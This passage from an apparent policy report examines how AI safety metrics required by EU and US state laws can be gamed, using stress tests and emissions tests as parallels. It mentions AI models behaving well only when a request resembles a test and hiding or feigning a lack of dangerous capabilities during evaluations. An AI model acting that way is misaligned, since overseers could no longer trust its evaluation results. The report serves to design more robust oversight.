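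The European rule is fully public, but traffic, weather and route vary between tests. A manufacturer cannot prepare for one sequence of speeds, so the easiest way to pass is to build a car that is clean in most conditions. Roadside sensors have since recorded much lower emissions from diesels approved under the new rules than from early Euro 6 models, though better exhaust technology was also becoming more common. The road test still covers only a limited range of temperatures, altitudes and driving styles, and a manufacturer could save money by cutting back emission controls outside that range.

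### Which AI metrics resemble each case

A bank that knows the Fed's model can change what it owns. The change is usually legal and lasts after the test, but it may move risk to places where the model underestimates it. A car programmed to detect an emissions test changes only how it runs during the test. Keeping the limit for nitrogen oxides secret would not have stopped Volkswagen, because its software only had to detect the test.

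| AI metric | Likely form of gaming | Closer parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted score for security controls, staffing and reported incidents | Moving effort to whatever the formula rewards too generously | Stress test |
| Fixed set of dangerous requests | Behaving well only when a request looks like the test | Laboratory emissions test |
| Test of dangerous capabilities | Hiding an ability during the test | Laboratory emissions test |
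| Random sample of real conversations | Neglecting dangers that rarely appear in the sample | Road test |

A regulator using a weighted score needs a second estimate of the same risks, such as the one an unpublished stress-test model provides. If the metric instead uses a fixed set of requests, a model may recognise even a secret test, so it is better to measure behaviour in use. An auditor could sample conversations that have already taken place, which leaves no separate test to recognise. This works well for common failures, but if only one conversation in 100,000 contains a request for help with a weapon, a sample of 100,000 would include about one, and the auditor would still need a purpose-built test.

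## Documents: the indicators AI developers report today

As of late 2026, the main American and European laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to write documents, and the numbers in these laws determine which companies must do so and how quickly. None of these laws requires a developer to reach a particular safety score, whereas bank stress tests and vehicle emissions tests produce figures with legal consequences.

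### What the laws ask for

The European Union's AI Act has covered new general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", mainly those trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the threshold given by GPAI Safeguards. According to the research centre CSET, developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A developer can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, and regulators then presume that it complies with the Act.

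The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) left out key performance indicators (KPIs), which would have been compliance metrics in the full sense, and said not to expect any in the final version. Under the final *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories accept that they will often need measures that match at least "the state of the art". This standard rises when the best companies improve, but it gives outsiders no figure to check. Signatories also write a safety framework, which the code defines as a "high-level description" of their processes (quoted by METR, 2025, an organisation that evaluates AI models). They must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model before it goes on the market (BCLP, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

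California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) places most of its duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a framework that describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards and protects its models from theft. It must also summarise its risk assessments whenever it releases a new model. The company picks its own thresholds, but breaking its framework can cost it up to $1 million per violation.

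The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes nearly the same duties from January 2027. Illinois went further in July 2026, becoming the first state to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). A draft of California's SB 53 also included yearly audits, starting in 2030, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, but the final law omits them. Another analysis for the California Legislature records that amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made companies' assessments of the risks from internal use confidential.

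Company frameworks and the Foundation Model Transparency Index also provide indicators, though neither has legal force of its own. Companies sometimes set a numerical limit in their frameworks. The index, run by academic researchers, scores each company out of 100. It awards points for disclosing information, so a company can earn a point by publishing a test result even if the result is bad.

| Source | Numbers | Documents |
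|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | 10²⁵ operations; incident reports within 2 to 15 days | Safety framework; report on each model for the AI Office |
| California | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue; incident reports within 15 days | Published framework; transparency report on each model |
| New York, from 2027 | Same size limits; incident reports within 72 hours | Same as California |
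| Illinois, in stages from 2027 | Same size limits; incident reports within 72 hours | Same as California, plus a yearly audit report |
| Company frameworks | Occasionally a limit that the company chose | The framework itself |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Score out of 100 for disclosure | None |

A regulator comparing developers' safety today would have to build a metric from these sources. Candidates include training compute, a published framework, a score on a public safety benchmark, reported incidents, the time to fix reported flaws, and outside audit findings.

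### Training compute

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the only one of the six with a threshold in these laws. It indicates roughly how capable a model may be, not how safely its developer handles it. A developer that trains with 0.99 × 10²⁶ operations is exempt from most of the American rules that apply to a rival using 1.01 × 10²⁶ for an almost identical model.

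Staying below the compute threshold is a large sacrifice if it means giving up capability, but a smaller one if better methods achieve the same capability with less compute. California counts the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the original training run, so developers gain nothing by splitting training into stages. Its definition does not mention compute that another model uses to produce the training data, which a developer might try to leave out. Outsiders can estimate compute from what a company says about its chips and training time, but an exact figure requires the company's records.

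These weaknesses matter little if a regulator uses compute only to decide which companies to examine. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of who is covered. One factor it must consider is whether outsiders could verify that a company is covered.

### Published frameworks and the pressure of a release

Publishing a framework takes some staff time but doesn't require a company to improve safety. A company can also improve its record of compliance by promising less. Most of the evidence about whether companies keep their promises comes from critics, because outsiders can read a framework but rarely see the decisions made under it.

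Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several disputes from 2025 and 2026. It draws on the Midas Project's database of changes to company safety policies.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. Gallagher argues that, under OpenAI's framework, this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to evaluate. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity in the text.

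In the same month, Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, then added that Google had confirmed the model's safety in further tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out seven days later with separate safety documentation. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think users already had this newer model, but her evidence is indirect.

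Anthropic dropped a commitment rather than reinterpreting it. Until February 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the original policy, said the commitment had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic had also written a separate, thinner document to comply with SB 53, according to Gallagher, so the law did not bind it to the more detailed promises in its voluntary policy.

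In the standard model of strategic classification, the regulator commits to a rule and the developer then responds. Here the developer writes the rule, sees its model's results and then decides what the rule means. These cases can be explained without bad faith, because even an honest company could read an unclear sentence in its own favour when a release depends on it. An independent body that ruled on disputed wording before a release would restore the standard order, but Gallagher notes that no such body exists.

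The fines are too small to have the same effect. She says Anthropic's annual revenue was nearly $20 billion at the time, so $1 million was about 26 minutes of sales. If a new model brought in 1 per cent of that revenue, delaying it by a week would cost about $3.8 million, more than the $3 million maximum fine for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois. A company may fear bad publicity or a lawsuit more than the fine.

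### Benchmark scores, before and after safeguards

xAI's framework of August 2025 contained a real pass mark. The company would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on MASK, a public test of honesty. Gallagher reports that a week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent, and explained that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent.

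The theory predicts a score just inside the limit when a developer does only as much as it needs to pass, but such a score could also reflect real improvement or luck. On a test with 1,000 independent questions, a measured rate of 49 per cent has a margin of error of about 3 points. Outsiders can rerun a public test to check the score, but they cannot easily find out whether the developer trained on the test. They could learn more by testing the model on new questions of the same kind, drawn after the model's release.

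A single safety score can also mislead even when nobody games it. Suppose model P could give useful answers to 10 of 100 dangerous questions but refuses 5 of them, while model Q could give useful answers to 50 but refuses 45. Each gives five useful answers, so they get the same score. If a thief copies both models and removes their safeguards, P will give 10 useful answers and Q will give 50.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should report both what a model can do without safeguards and how it behaves with them. They found that leading companies rarely evaluated models both ways, used inconsistent methods and often reported results too vaguely to inform policy. As of early 2025, OpenAI had reported both kinds of result for its o1 model, while Google had reported only results with safeguards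 for Gemini 1.5, according to *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a summary of the same research.

The researchers compared four models to show why both figures matter. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated capability with chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests.

| Model | Accuracy on harmless chemistry questions | Share of dangerous requests it complied with |
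|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

The last three models look similar on compliance alone, but a stolen copy of o1 would be the most useful to an attacker. o1 looks as dangerous as GPT-4o when only knowledge is considered. All four models are now old, and the researchers call their cut-offs (60 per cent for accuracy and 20 per cent for compliance) arbitrary, so the table is better evidence for the method than for any conclusion about a current product.

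Reporting both figures does not prevent gaming, because a developer wants both to be low. Training a model to feign ignorance of chemistry would lower both. An evaluator can counter this by giving every model the same extra training before the capability test, as described earlier. SB 53 requires companies to summarise their risk assessments and the results, but does not require them to test both versions.

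### Why a low incident count can mislead

A falling number of incidents seems like the most natural sign of safety. But the number a regulator receives depends on three things:

reported incidents = actual incidents × share the developer notices × share it reports

A developer's reported incident count can fall because fewer incidents occur, because it detects fewer, or because it discloses fewer. Only the first makes anyone safer, so a metric that rewards low counts also rewards poor monitoring and nondisclosure. For example, a hypothetical developer K has a quarter as many incidents as developer L but detects and discloses a much larger share of them. K therefore reports twice as many incidents as L and scores worse.

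| | Developer K | Developer L |
|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 10 | 40 |
| Incidents the developer notices | 8 | 20 |
| Incidents it reports | 8 | 4 |
| Incidents outsiders find | 5 | 20 |
| Incidents on both lists | 4 | 2 |

The state laws do more to discourage developers from withholding reports of incidents than from failing to look for them. All three states can fine a large developer for failing to report a critical safety incident. But California's deadline begins when the developer discovers the incident, and the other two states' deadlines begin when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. A company that keeps few logs will discover fewer incidents. Signatories of the European code commit to looking for incidents, including by following media reports, research papers and incident databases and by giving users a way to report problems, according to the Future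 of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting and Government Notifications* (2025). The European Commission considers it essential that companies have such tracking in place before a serious incident occurs, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

A regulator can estimate how many incidents a developer has not reported by comparing its reports with a list of incidents that outsiders found. Ecologists use the same method to count animals. Outsiders found five of K's incidents, and K had reported four of them. If that is typical, K reports 80 per cent of its incidents, so its eight reports imply a total of ten. L had reported only two of the 20 that outsiders found, or 10 per cent, so its four reports imply a total of 40. The outsiders' list could come from members of the public, because all three states must let them report critical safety incidents.

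The estimate assumes that outsiders are no more likely to find an incident if the company has reported it. But conspicuous incidents will tend to appear on both lists, which makes the estimated total too low. The small counts also make the estimate very rough. Still, the share of outsiders' findings that a developer had already reported would be a better public metric than the raw count, because honest reporting raises that share. A developer could raise it further by reporting every trivial fault, which would burden the regulator but wouldn't hide any incidents.

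Legal definitions limit how much any incident count can reveal, and counts under different definitions are not comparable. In California, the theft of a model is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, and an uncontrolled model counts only if it has injured someone or has deceived its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe, so most developers will probably report zero in most years. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine safety-critical industries, covers violations of people's rights as well as safety incidents but mostly leaves out attacks on AI systems.

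In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) also propose collecting reports of near misses, in which something went wrong but nobody was harmed. Near misses are more common than disasters, so they provide more data, but they are also easier to hide. To encourage reporting, Kolt and colleagues suggest sharing safety information only with developers that contribute their own.

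The states instead encourage honest reporting by keeping incident reports confidential. They exempt the reports from public-records laws and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Developers therefore risk less by reporting honestly, but the public will have no incident count for any individual developer.

### Time taken to fix reported flaws

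Repair time is easier to check than an incident count, because the person who reports a flaw knows when they reported it and can test whether the repair worked. The American laws set no deadline for repairs. Under the European code, the final report on an incident is due 60 days after the company resolves it, however long the resolution takes.

The obvious way for a developer to lower its average repair time is to fix easy flaws first. If it fixes nine minor flaws in two days each and leaves a severe one open for a year, its average for completed repairs is still two days. A regulator should therefore count unfinished repairs and publish separate figures for severe flaws, such as the share still open after 30 days. The developer could then dispute which flaws are severe, so someone else should assign the severity ratings.

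A developer can also block the exact prompt in a report without fixing the underlying weakness. To check for this, an auditor could draw ten closed reports at random and try new versions of each attack. The auditor would have a 97 per cent chance of catching at least one superficial repair if three in ten repairs were superficial, and a 65 per cent chance if one in ten were. The developer can know the full procedure, because the surest way to pass is to make repairs that also work against new versions.

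Repair speed measures how well a company responds to known problems, but on its own it is a poor measure of how safe a system is. A developer that has 100 dangerous flaws and repairs them quickly may be less safe than one that has two and repairs them slowly. A company that discourages outside testing will also learn of fewer flaws to fix.

### Findings of an outside audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor sees unredacted documents, states whether the company has "substantially complied", and describes any material deviation. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The company then publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

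Deceiving a competent auditor with good access should be much harder than training on a published test. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and could look for a more lenient one the following year. The state, too, receives only the redacted report, so outsiders have little besides the auditor's reputation by which to judge the audit.

The audit covers the Act's section on frameworks and transparency reports. The duty to report incidents to the state is in a different section, so the auditor need not check whether the company reported every incident. The Act also does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is adequate. Gallagher argues that Anthropic would probably pass an audit of its SB 53 document, because the document is easy to comply with. She proposes that an independent body write the standards under government supervision, as in American accounting. She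 also reports the opposing view of the policy analyst Dean Ball, that the technology is changing too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards and that technologists should take the lead.

### The six indicators compared

The table below is this report's own application of the theory in the earlier sections, not a published rating. A "better" figure is one that makes the developer look safer.

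| Indicator | Does a better figure require greater safety? | Cost of faking, against the stake | Can outsiders verify it? | What an auditor could draw at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No | Moderate if the developer gives up capability, low if nobody checks its records | Only roughly | Periods of computing records |
| Published framework | No | Very low | They can read it, but not see whether the company follows it | Past release decisions |
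| Public benchmark score | No | Low if the questions are public | They can rerun the test, but not rule out training on it | New questions of the same kind |
| Reported incidents | No, because silence also lowers the count | Low unless others find the incidents | Partly, by comparing lists | Days of system logs |
| Repair time | Partly, if retests use new versions of the attack | Moderate with retests, low without | Yes, for flaws that they reported | Closed reports to retest |
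| Audit findings | Only if the standard is demanding | High if the auditor is independent and has good access | Barely, beyond the redacted report | Files, dates and systems to inspect |

The regulator receives all six indicators as reports, even those that describe useful activities, so none is a causal feature in that form. Repair time and audit findings come closest to making real safety the easiest way to get a good result, and both depend on checks that the developer cannot predict. Requiring good figures on all six would make faking take more work, but a longer checklist also makes it more likely that a mixture of unsafe models could pass.

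### Transparency, confidential audits and expiry dates

The case for public transparency is that many people can look for mistakes. The California Legislature, in its findings for SB 53, called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" because some developers' voluntary disclosures were inconsistent. Public frameworks let Gallagher compare OpenAI's and Google's promises with their releases, but she had to rely on the companies' own accounts of what they had tested.

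Brundage and colleagues want auditors to fill that gap, because readers can rarely tell from public information whether a company has softened or withheld a bad result. They also propose four assurance levels, so that readers can tell a superficial audit from a deep one. The first is the best of current practice. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, gives auditors more access and relies less on company statements. An auditor working at the fourth level could rule out significant deception. They concede that the top two levels are not yet feasible, so for now a determined company could mislead its auditor and still receive a favourable audit.

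Their proposal also relies on somebody checking the auditors. They recommend a body to set standards for audit firms and revoke the accreditation of bad ones, and standard contracts to stop companies from shopping for a lenient firm. Without such a body, the public would have to trust a firm that the developer pays instead of trusting the developer itself.

A metric can stop being useful even if it is published and audited. The essay in Issues in Science and Technology proposes that every major evaluation framework should expire unless reviewers confirm that it still tracks what it was meant to measure. A standing body would watch for four warning signs: scores that suddenly approach the maximum, shrinking differences between the best systems, test gains that don't carry over to the real world, and test questions in training data.

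The refusal test at the start of this reference would have shown the second warning sign, since the gap between the highest and lowest scores fell from 48 points to 2. But real improvement could also have narrowed the gap, and test questions in training data do not prove that a score is false, as the strongest models' results on new arithmetic problems showed. Comparison with real-world outcomes is therefore the most useful of the four signs, but the essay cites a finding by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that monitoring after release remains underdeveloped.

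Even with good outcome data, the review would be imprecise because the industry is small. If a metric had a correlation of 0.5 with an independent measure of safety across 20 developers, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.1 and 0.8. The reviewers would need evidence from individual systems and many tests, not just one figure per company. The essay also recommends using several metrics that constrain one another instead of a single combined score, and several evaluators with different incentives.

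A fixed expiry date may come too late, because a developer can adapt to a published test within weeks. Brundage and colleagues suggest attaching conditions to each finding, so that it lapses automatically when an important assumption stops being true, for example because the company changed the model. This matters for a yearly audit like the one in Illinois, because a company that released a new model every two months would release five between audits.

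The regulator must also decide what happens when a metric lapses. If the requirement disappears, developers that dislike it have a reason to delay the review. Requiring a full inspection until the regulator approves a replacement would give developers a reason to help finish the review. The current state laws contain only a weak version of such a review. California's annual review concerns which companies and models the law covers, while the yearly reports in New York and Illinois may recommend changes to the law. None of the three laws requires anyone to test whether companies' published documents can be used to tell safe developers from unsafe ones.
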